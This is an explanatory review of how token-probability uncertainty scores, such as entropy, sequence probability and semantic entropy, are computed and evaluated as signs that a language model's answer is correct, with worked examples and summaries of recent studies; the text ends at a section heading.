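# Token-probability uncertainty as a sign of whether a language model's answer is right

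## How uncertainty and answer quality are measured

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. Users normally see only the words, but anyone who can read the probabilities can combine them into an uncertainty score for the answer. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the probabilities.

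Researchers hope that high uncertainty marks wrong answers. Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a warning sign that takes little compute would be very useful. Researchers disagree about how good a sign the probabilities give, and part of the disagreement is about measurement. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that uncertainty has no true value to look up. An uncertainty score therefore has to be tested against something else. The test needs a target (nearly always correctness), a criterion for deciding whether an answer meets the target, and a metric for how well the score tracks those decisions. Results from two studies that use the same score but different criteria or metrics don't measure the same thing.

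### One token

By its last layer, the model has condensed the text so far into a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. Multiplying that vector by a matrix gives one raw score per token, the logit, which may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a token $v$ with logit $z_v$,

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1.

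This example uses a prompt that asks for the capital of Australia and a vocabulary of four tokens with invented logits. The last column gives the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability, which *LogitScope* (Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca, 2026) calls the token's surprisal.

| Token | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.681 | 0.38 |
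| Sydney | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.251 | 1.38 |
| Melbourne | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.056 | 2.88 |
| Perth | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.012 | 4.38 |

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Canberra's logit is 1 higher than Sydney's, so Canberra is $e^1 \approx 2.72$ times as probable. Adding 100 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

The plainest measure of confidence here is the probability of the token that the model outputs, 0.681 under greedy decoding. Token entropy uses the whole column instead. It is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability:

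$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

In the example, the entropy is 0.824 nats, on a scale from 0 (one token has all the probability) to $\ln 4 = 1.386$ (all four are equally likely). The top-two margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, 0.68 − 0.25 = 0.43. If sampling picks Sydney, the probability of the chosen token drops to 0.251, but the entropy and the margin don't change, since neither depends on which token is chosen.

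Self-certainty also uses the whole distribution, but it gives every token the same weight. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average of the surprisals minus the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This gives 2.259 − 1.386 = 0.873 for the table above, and would give 0 for a flat distribution. Because the weights are equal, very unlikely tokens can dominate the result. If Perth's logit falls from −1 to −9, its probability drops from about 1% to almost 0. Entropy then falls from 0.824 to 0.767, while self-certainty more than triples, to 2.86.

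All of these measures have top-T versions for people who can see only the T most likely tokens. For instance, *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) rescales the probabilities of those T tokens to add up to 1 before taking their entropy.

### A whole answer

Most answers have several tokens, and there is more than one way to combine the positions. The sequence probability multiplies them:

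$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $T$ the length of the answer. In top-T, $T$ instead means the number of candidate tokens kept. Every factor is at most 1, so the product tends to shrink as the answer grows. The mean log-probability corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the product by $T$. Its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the exponential of its negative is the perplexity.

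Other measures do not multiply the token probabilities together. The minimum token probability uses only the lowest probability among the answer's tokens, because Bouchard and colleagues reason that one low-confidence token may be enough to make an answer unreliable. Mean token entropy averages the entropy at each token position, and the top-two margin is also averaged across positions. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) distinguishes sequence probability and perplexity, which use only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, from mean token entropy, which also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the alternatives.

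These measures can disagree about which of two answers is more likely to be right. Suppose a model gives three-token answers, A and B, to two different questions. In A, each token has probability 0.80, and a single alternative token has the other 0.20. In B, the first two tokens each have probability 0.99, with one alternative at 0.01. B's third token has probability 0.55, with nine alternatives at 0.05 each.

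| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.512 | 0.539 | B |
| Mean log-probability | −0.223 | −0.206 | B |
| Mean top-two margin | 0.60 | 0.82 | B |
| Minimum token probability | 0.80 | 0.55 | A |
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 0.500 | 0.596 | A |

Which result to prefer depends on the role of B's third token. If it is the digit that determines a date, the minimum reflects the token that matters most to whether the answer is right. If it is one of ten interchangeable adjectives, its low probability has little to do with whether the answer is right, and A scores better on the minimum only because of how the answers are worded.

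Sequence probability and mean log-probability can also rank answers of different lengths in opposite orders. A ten-token answer with probability 0.90 at every position has a sequence probability of 0.349, well below A's 0.512, but its mean log-probability of −0.105 is better than A's. Averaging can also hide a doubtful token. Nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.55 have a geometric mean of 0.96, although the one doubtful token may be the only part of the sentence that answers the question. Some methods therefore weight the tokens. TokenSAR, which Agnimo and colleagues include in their comparison, deletes each token in turn, uses a second model to measure how much the answer's meaning changes, and gives more weight to tokens whose deletion changes it more.

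The name of a score in a published paper does not always match its formula. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced a software library of the same name, which researchers use to compute scores in later comparisons. Agnimo and colleagues examined its code and found that the score called "Perplexity" is the logarithm of the perplexity, and that "Maximum Sequence Probability" is the negative logarithm of the sequence probability. Taking a logarithm does not change the order of the answers, but the negative sign reverses it, so a higher "Maximum Sequence Probability" score means more uncertainty. The values of both scores are not comparable with those in a paper that uses the textbook definitions.

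### Deciding whether an answer is right

A correctness function scores an answer against a reference. Exact match gives 1 if the two strings are identical after some tidying and 0 if they are not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a large set of reading-comprehension questions, used both, and its recipe is still in use; *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the current version step by step. One puts both texts in lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", collapses repeated spaces, and counts the words that the two texts share. Then

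$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of the two. If the two texts share no words, F1 is 0. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in both texts. Many questions have more than one reference answer, and the model's answer then gets its highest score against any of them. The benchmark reports the average over questions.

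*SQuAD* gives "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as an example of two answers that differ without really disagreeing. If the shorter phrase is the reference, two of the longer phrase's four words match it, since the scoring ignores "the". The longer phrase therefore gets a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, but an exact-match score of 0.

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. For the reference "Sweden", *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the answer "Sweden" an F1 of 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" an F1 of 0.40. The second score would be 0.50 under the SQuAD rules, which ignore articles such as "the". The wrong answer "Not Sweden" would get 0.67.

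A judging model, which is a second language model that checks whether an answer agrees with the reference, avoids some of these problems. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, give the example of the reference "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the answer "the FBI". A judging model can recognise the match, but the answer fails exact match and gets an F1 score of zero because it shares no words with the reference. The judge can also err, and *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) warns that its verdicts vary with its capability and the wording of its instructions.

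Papers measure answer quality in different ways. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 26 used a judging model, 19 used an F1-style overlap score, 14 used exact or approximate string matching, and 6 used human labels. Some papers used more than one method.

Several of the metrics below require each answer to be labelled right or wrong, so researchers who start from F1 have to pick a cut-off, and their choice can change the label. For example, "The country is Sweden", which has an F1 of 0.40, counts as right with a cut-off of 0.2, one of the settings Ilia and Aziz tried, but wrong with a cut-off of 0.5. Papers also differ in what they mean by F1. For long answers, Agnimo and colleagues use a version based on factual claims supported by the evidence rather than on word overlap.

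### Comparing scores with verdicts

A confidence score can be judged on calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the difference as one between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are the errors. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model that reports 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. However, its score doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

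Five invented answers are enough to show how the usual metrics work. The last column applies a cut-off of 0.5 to F1.

| Answer | Confidence | F1 | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.00 | no |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | yes |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | no |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The table has six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in five of them (the exception is answer 4, which has lower confidence than answer 3), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

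Spearman correlation ranks the numbers in each column and measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. It uses F1 directly, without a cut-off, and is 0.70 here.

To calculate expected calibration error, answers are grouped into bins by confidence. The error is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. With one boundary at 0.8, the error for the table is 0.16; moving the boundary to 0.875 raises it to 0.22. The table has only five answers, which exaggerates the effect, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize papers for rarely justifying their choice of bins. The Brier score, a related metric, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

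The prediction-rejection ratio starts from a procedure. One rejects the most uncertain answers first and tracks the average quality of those that remain, which gives a curve, and the ratio compares the area under that curve with what random rejection and a perfect ordering would achieve:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{score}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

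A value of 1 means the score does as well as perfect knowledge of which answers are bad, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse than chance. If quality is measured as right or wrong, and the area is a simple average over the five possible numbers of retained answers, the table gives (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600), or about 0.75. Papers differ in how much of the curve they use. Agnimo and colleagues continue to full rejection, while *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) stops at 75% rejection, because nobody would deploy a system that rejects everything.

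Dividing every confidence in the table by ten leaves AUROC, the Spearman correlation and the prediction-rejection ratio unchanged, because the order of the answers stays the same. The expected calibration error, with the same two groups of answers, rises from 0.16 to 0.52. This matters for token-probability scores because many of them are not on a probability scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that calibration metrics require scores that can be read as probabilities, while AUROC does not. A mean token entropy of 0.596 nats, for example, can't be read as a 60% chance that the answer is right. Sequence probability is a real probability, but it is the probability of producing one exact string, and it takes further argument to infer from it the probability that the string is true. AUROC is therefore a natural choice for comparing such scores,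 and about 60% of the papers that Ilia and Aziz surveyed use it.

### Acting on the score

A system usually accepts answers that score above a threshold and handles the rest differently. With a threshold of 0.8, it would accept three of the five answers above, one of them wrong, and reject one right answer. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong answers accepted but increases the number of right answers rejected, and lowering it does the opposite. The better the score discriminates, the fewer right answers the system has to reject to avoid the same number of wrong ones. Calibration matters when somebody wants a rule such as "answer only if the chance of being right is at least 95%" but has no labelled examples for finding the threshold by trial.

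When a system rejects an answer, it can abstain, pass the answer to a person or another program for review, or retrieve documents and try again using them. Liang and colleagues add asking the user to clarify the question and rechecking the model's reasoning. The right choice depends on the source of the uncertainty, which can't be identified from a single number. Goloburda and colleagues match actions to sources. If the model lacks the knowledge, abstaining or retrieving makes sense. If the question is ambiguous, the system should ask what the user meant. If the question has many good answers (name an animal that lives in the desert), the model may spread its probability over all of them, so the uncertainty is no reason to withhold the answer.

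Whether these uncertainty measures work depends on what token probabilities contain, and there are four main views on that. The optimistic view is that the probabilities signal correctness, because a model concentrates probability when it has the relevant knowledge and spreads it when it does not. A sceptical view is that they mostly reflect the choice of words. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that token entropy stays entirely at the level of tokens, which is why methods such as semantic entropy first group sampled answers by meaning. A third view, which goes back to *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025), is that the logits measure how much evidence the model has for each token, and softmax discards their absolute size. Liang and colleagues favour using the hidden state, from which the logits are computed, because each later step can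 lose information about correctness but cannot add any.

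## The case that token probabilities signal correctness

The optimistic view starts from how developers train language models. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text. The training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the surprisal (negative log-probability) of the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.90, the loss is 0.11 nats, and if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.61 nats. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context.

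### Why honest probabilities give the lowest loss

Suppose a certain passage in the training text continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and with "Sydney" 30% of the time. The model gives Canberra a probability of $q$ and Sydney the rest. Its expected loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

| Probability given to Canberra | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 |
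| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The slope of $L$ is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.7$, and the curve rises on both sides of that point. By the same calculation, the expected loss for any frequency $p$ is lowest at $q = p$. A loss with this property is called a proper loss, the standard term used in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). Not every plausible loss is proper. If the loss were simply 1 minus the probability of the token that came next, the expected loss would be $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is lowest when the model puts all the probability on Canberra. The logarithm prevents this because it penalizes an overconfident miss so heavily.

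A real network can't set each probability separately, though, and Błasiok and colleagues warn that minimizing a proper loss over a restricted family of models may not produce calibration. Their example is logistic regression, which has to fit the data with one smooth S-shaped curve. If the true probability moves in steps, from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the curve with the lowest loss is badly miscalibrated.

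They replace the global argument with a local one. For two-outcome predictions and a strictly proper loss (one minimised only by predicting the true probabilities), a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for relabelling its outputs would lower the loss. Suppose events it gives a 70% chance happen only 60% of the time. Its expected log loss on those events is 0.696, and replacing every 70% with 60% would reduce that to 0.673. A large network could make this kind of correction with a few extra layers. If training continues until such easy improvements run out, the network should be close to calibrated, even if it is far from the best possible predictor.

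The improvement has to hold on new text too. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their loss on the training set was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Language models train on so much text that the two losses are nearly the same. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also argue that miscalibration is small after pretraining.

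### From tokens to answers

All of this concerns the next token in a text. Inferring the chance that an answer is right requires extra assumptions.

The training text has to be right about as often as the answers need to be. In the example, the probability of 0.7 reflects how often the text continues with "Canberra", although Canberra is always the capital. If the text mostly repeated a misconception, a model could give the misconception a high probability and still be perfectly calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues accept that large collections of text inevitably contain errors and half-truths. Optimists reply that on most ordinary questions the errors differ from one another while the correct statements match, so the truth still gets the largest share. This is plausible for capitals but much less so for popular myths.

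A model trained on error-free text would still make errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed that a calibrated pretrained model must get some arbitrary facts wrong. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from the rest of its training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one with pretraining only) to give false answers for at least 20% of birthday facts.

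The optimistic view can hold even if wrong answers are common, as long as they come with low confidence. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday would spread its probability over many dates, so any date it produced would have a low probability. An uncertainty score should catch this kind of error.

The other assumption is about wording. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete answers when the question is about the capital of France:

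| Answer | Sequence probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.45 |
| It's Paris | 0.25 |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.15 |
| Rome | 0.10 |
| It's Rome | 0.05 |

The most likely string has a probability of only 0.45, but the model gives 0.85 to answers that mean Paris. If calibration holds for answers at all, 0.85 is the number that should match the frequency of being right. In symbols, if $B$ is a function that assigns each answer $y$ to a meaning, the probability of the meaning $k$ is

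$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,B(y)=k} p(y \mid x)$$

Nothing in the training loss mentions meanings, so it isn't obvious that these sums should be calibrated.

### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the relabelling argument from single predictions to whole answers, which gives a reason to expect base models, at least, to be calibrated over the meanings of their answers. Suppose that when a model puts 70% on its most likely meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Reducing the probability of every string with that meaning would then lower the model's loss. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over its most likely meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

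But the model writes one token at a time. To make all the Paris answers less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, before any wording is fixed. It can do this only if it can already estimate, from the question alone, how its answers will divide between Paris and Rome, though it doesn't need to identify the correct one. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration when the model was trained with cross-entropy and can easily predict the distribution of its own answers. They fully prove only the link between calibration and loss. Their claim that pretraining finds the easy improvements is a conjecture with partial support.

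They tested it in more than 650 evaluations, on models from four families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question they sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple matching was not enough. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence, and counted the answer as right if that group matched the reference.

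Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a full sentence. This included models with under a billion parameters, although they answered far fewer questions correctly. That fits the theory, in which calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, not on how many it gets right. Models trained further to follow instructions were often poorly calibrated, and most of them were overconfident. Base models were also poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems before answering. In this case they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even though many of the 50 samples gave a different one.

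Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism separately. They attached small trainable add-ons to base models of five sizes and trained them to predict, from a question alone, how the original model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. This test is better evidence than the calibration results alone because it needs no reference answers and could easily have contradicted the proposed mechanism.

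The theory covers only test questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Their method also takes a lot of compute, because it uses fifty samples per question to approximate the sum over phrasings. A score from a single answer does not include this sum. The study establishes that a base model's probabilities contain information about correctness, but it leaves open whether a score that takes little compute can recover enough of it.

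### The early evidence

Researchers used softmax probabilities to find errors before large language models existed. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) studied classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. They used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87 on three standard image sets, ranging from handwritten digits to colour pictures in 100 categories. But the probabilities were far too high. Wrong answers averaged 86%, 80% and 66% on the same three sets, and the digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the probability is misleading as a confidence level but still good for detecting errors, because wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than right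 ones.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested calibration in large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated in this format, even on TruthfulQA. Nakkiran and colleagues were writing about answers in the model's own words, so this result doesn't contradict them. A TruthfulQA question may be considerably easier when the model sees the true option next to the popular myth.

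Kadavath and colleagues would not have expected calibration without the lettered options, since a model can split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Changing the last option to "none of the above" hurt accuracy and calibration.

They also tried simple scores on free-form answers. The mean log-probability of the greedy answer somewhat separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia and programming problems. They used the mean instead of the sum because harder programming problems need longer answers, so a sum would partly measure length. The entropy over 200 sampled answers also separated right from wrong on trivia, but on programming it became less reliable as the models got larger. The larger models were solving harder problems and writing many different correct programs, so a spread of answers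 no longer meant a lack of knowledge. The case that token probabilities signal correctness is therefore strongest for questions with one short answer, and most of the recent evidence comes from such questions.

### One pass compared with ten samples

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a very simple score. The model writes one greedy answer, and they find the first token with real content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They keep the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

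$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. A score of 1 means that one token has all the probability. With 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another the score is 0.93, and with five equally likely tokens it is 0.65. The reasoning is that in a short factual answer the first token usually commits the model to a particular name or place. It also avoids some of the trouble with phrasing, since there is little room for variation before the name.

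The comparison method sampled ten more answers, grouped them by meaning, and used the share that agreed with the greedy answer. Gabriel and Wang tested both methods on 1,000 factual questions from each of two datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, using three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Score | Mean AUROC, PopQA | Mean AUROC, TriviaQA | Overall |
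|---|---|---|---|
| First-token score | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The first-token score requires generating about one eleventh as much text as the sampling method. It performs slightly better than sampling, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average over the first-token score alone, so on these questions the first token already provided most of the information about the answer that ten samples could.

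Gabriel and Wang do not expect the score to detect confident errors, and they warn that the result may not hold for long answers or larger models. Their result shows that one pass can match ten samples, but because they left out sequence probability, it does not show that the first token is more informative than the rest of the answer.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, did include sequence probability. Their own score, PRO, uses the probabilities of the most likely answers. The "top K" in their method are complete answers and not tokens, so it isn't a top-T measure in the usual sense. They generate ten answers by beam search, a procedure that looks for high-probability strings, and keep those above a probability threshold. If the kept answers have probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$, the score is

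$$\text{PRO} = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

This score is a lower bound on the entropy over all possible answers. Any answer outside the list is at most as likely as the last one kept, so its surprisal is at least $-\ln p_K$. For example, if the two best answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, every other answer has a probability of at most 0.2, so the entropy is at least 1.15 nats however the remaining 0.3 is divided among them. If only one answer is kept, the score is the negative logarithm of its sequence probability.

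Nguyen and colleagues compared eight scores on three question sets with five models. PRO was best or joint best in 11 of the 15 combinations of question set and model. Its mean AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the sequence probability of the most likely answer and 0.618 for semantic entropy.

The lead of 0.024 over the single answer is hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues chose PRO's threshold separately for each combination using about 100 labelled examples, while the other methods ran with their recommended settings. PRO's proof also assumes that the answers are all different, but the calculation counts every copy. In one of their examples, about the sixth president of the United States, "John Quincy Adams" appears three times among the ten answers, each time with probability 0.455. The score is 0.40 with the copies included, but would be 1.36 if each answer were counted once.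 Repetition lowers the uncertainty, so some of PRO's success may come from agreement among the ten answers.

The more useful finding for the optimistic view is that the probability of a single answer, without tuning or grouping by meaning, did so much better than semantic entropy. Even that gap may be overstated. Nguyen and colleagues calculated semantic entropy from beam-search answers instead of the usual random samples, and they acknowledge that beam search limits how varied the answers are. They counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L F1, a measure of overlapping word sequences, was above 0.3. In a check on one model and one question set, PRO's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.832 as this cut-off moved between 0.1 and 0.5, though PRO stayed ahead of the other scores throughout.

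### Medical examination questions

Multiple-choice questions remove the phrasing problem because the answer is one letter. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) put 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination to nine models from 2024 or earlier. They asked each model for a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability of the letter.

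The stated confidence was a poor sign of correctness. Its typical value was 90 or more in every model, for both right and wrong answers, and its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. The probability of the answer letter did better in all nine models, with an AUROC between 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. More accurate models tended to have more informative probabilities. Token entropy did about as well as the letter's probability. The perplexity of the whole output did worse, 0.77 against 0.84 for one of the Llama models, which is unsurprising because the output also contained a fixed sentence and the stated confidence.

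GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. Answers with a token probability above the best threshold were right 98% of the time, and those below it 66% of the time. By these figures, a doctor who checked only the answers below the threshold would read about 28% of all the answers and find about 87% of the errors. Bentegeac and colleagues picked the threshold on the same questions, so new questions would probably give a slightly worse result. The threshold rounded to 100%, so even an answer letter with a probability of 99% fell below it.

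The probabilities were also generally too high, especially in the smaller models. The Brier score of the letter's probability was 0.09 for GPT-4o but 0.35 for Gemma 2-9b, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving every answer 50%. The ranking was sometimes poor too. On exam questions from mainland China, the AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, and 0.59 for the smaller Llama model, perhaps because their training data contained little Chinese text.

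### Ranking without calibration

The theory predicts calibrated probabilities in base models, while the practical results are mostly about ranking, often in chat models whose probabilities are miscalibrated but still predictive. Calibration can produce a useful ranking when confidence varies from question to question. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. It gets 70% of the answers right overall, and its AUROC is 0.74.

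If later training raised every 0.9 to 0.99 and every 0.5 to 0.95, the model would be badly overconfident, but the AUROC would stay at 0.74 because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. Overconfidence that preserves this order is therefore compatible with the optimistic view, however large it is. The view would be in doubt if later training gave wrong answers higher probabilities than right ones, or pushed all the probabilities so close to 1 that the differences disappeared.

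Proponents need to claim only that, on questions with short, definite answers, a score that takes almost no extra computation ranks right answers above wrong ones much more often than chance, and often about as well as methods that need many samples. They don't have to claim that a probability of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right, or that every wrong answer gets a low probability. Gabriel and Wang recommend using labelled examples of the task at hand to choose a threshold for the score. They also suggest that researchers report the first-token score as a baseline before claiming that a method requiring more computation is an improvement.

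## The case that token probabilities measure wording, not truth

A model may be sure of an answer and still have many ways to phrase it. Its token probabilities reflect uncertainty about both what to say and how to say it. Sceptics argue that this makes them a poor guide to correctness, because only uncertainty about content bears on whether the answer is right.

### How phrasing inflates uncertainty

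Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and the model gives these probabilities to complete answers:

| Answer | Sequence probability |
|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 |
| It is Paris | 0.35 |
| London | 0.25 |

The two most likely answers both mean Paris. If they are counted as different answers, the margin between them is only 0.05 and the entropy over the three strings is 1.08 nats, just below the maximum of 1.10, so by either measure the model is close to guessing. Adding their probabilities gives 0.75 for Paris and 0.25 for London, which raises the margin to 0.50 and lowers the entropy to 0.56 nats.

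If the second answer were "Rome", the model's probability would be split among three cities, but the margin and the string entropy would still be 0.05 and 1.08. No score that uses only the probabilities of the strings can distinguish these two cases.

The entropy over strings splits exactly into a part for meaning and a part for wording:

$$H(\text{strings}) = H(\text{meanings}) + \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, H(\text{wording} \mid k)$$

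Here $P(k \mid x)$ is again the total probability of meaning $k$. In the example, the entropy of 1.08 nats is the sum of 0.56 for meaning and 0.52 for wording. The wording part is the entropy of the near-even choice between "Paris" and "It is Paris", 0.69 nats, multiplied by the 0.75 probability that the answer is Paris.

The wording part of string entropy distorts a ranking of questions only if it varies between them, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the order. It is near zero for a question with one natural one-word answer but can be large for a question that invites a full sentence. A ranking by string entropy would then partly sort questions by how many ways their answers can be worded. If this is right, grouping answers by meaning should help little when answers are very short and much more when they are long.

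Scores from a single answer have the same problem. The sequence probability of "Paris" is 0.40, not 0.75. If "Paris", "It" and "London" are single tokens, the entropy at the first position is also 1.08 nats.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to remove the wording part. The calculation has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, with random sampling. Kuhn and colleagues mostly used ten answers per question.
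2. **Test for mutual entailment.** A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, reads two answers in both orders. Each answer comes with the question attached, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and implies nothing.
3. **Group.** Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other. "In May 1889" implies "in 1889", but not the reverse, so these two stay apart.
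4. **Sum.** The probability of a group is the sum of the sequence probabilities of its answers.
5. **Take the entropy** of the group probabilities.

With the three answers above, the last step gives 0.56 nats. Ten samples rarely cover every possible answer, so in practice the entropy is an estimate. Kuhn and colleagues' formula averages the negative log-probabilities of the groups, counting each group once. For the Paris example it gives 0.84 instead of 0.56, because London counts as much as Paris. They call the estimate unbiased, but that would require each group to count in proportion to its probability.

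A discrete version needs only the text of the answers, because it uses each group's share of the samples instead of the sequence probabilities. If seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean London, the entropy is 0.61 nats.

Even the discrete version of semantic entropy depends on token probabilities, because sampling draws answers in proportion to them. So if semantic entropy works, the probabilities must contain information about correctness. The sceptical argument is that this information is hard to read from the probability of one string.

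Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT models, which have only been pretrained. The models answered TriviaQA questions from memory and CoQA questions from a supplied passage. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA and 0.767 on CoQA. Length-corrected entropy over the sampled answers, without grouping them, had AUROCs of 0.802 and 0.753.

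These gains are smaller than we would expect if wording were the main problem. TriviaQA answers are mostly single words or short phrases, so there is little variation in wording for grouping to remove. CoQA answers are longer, yet grouping helped even less there. This may be because the length correction, which made a large difference on CoQA and none on TriviaQA, had already removed one of the main effects of wording from the ungrouped CoQA score.

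### The margin between two whole answers

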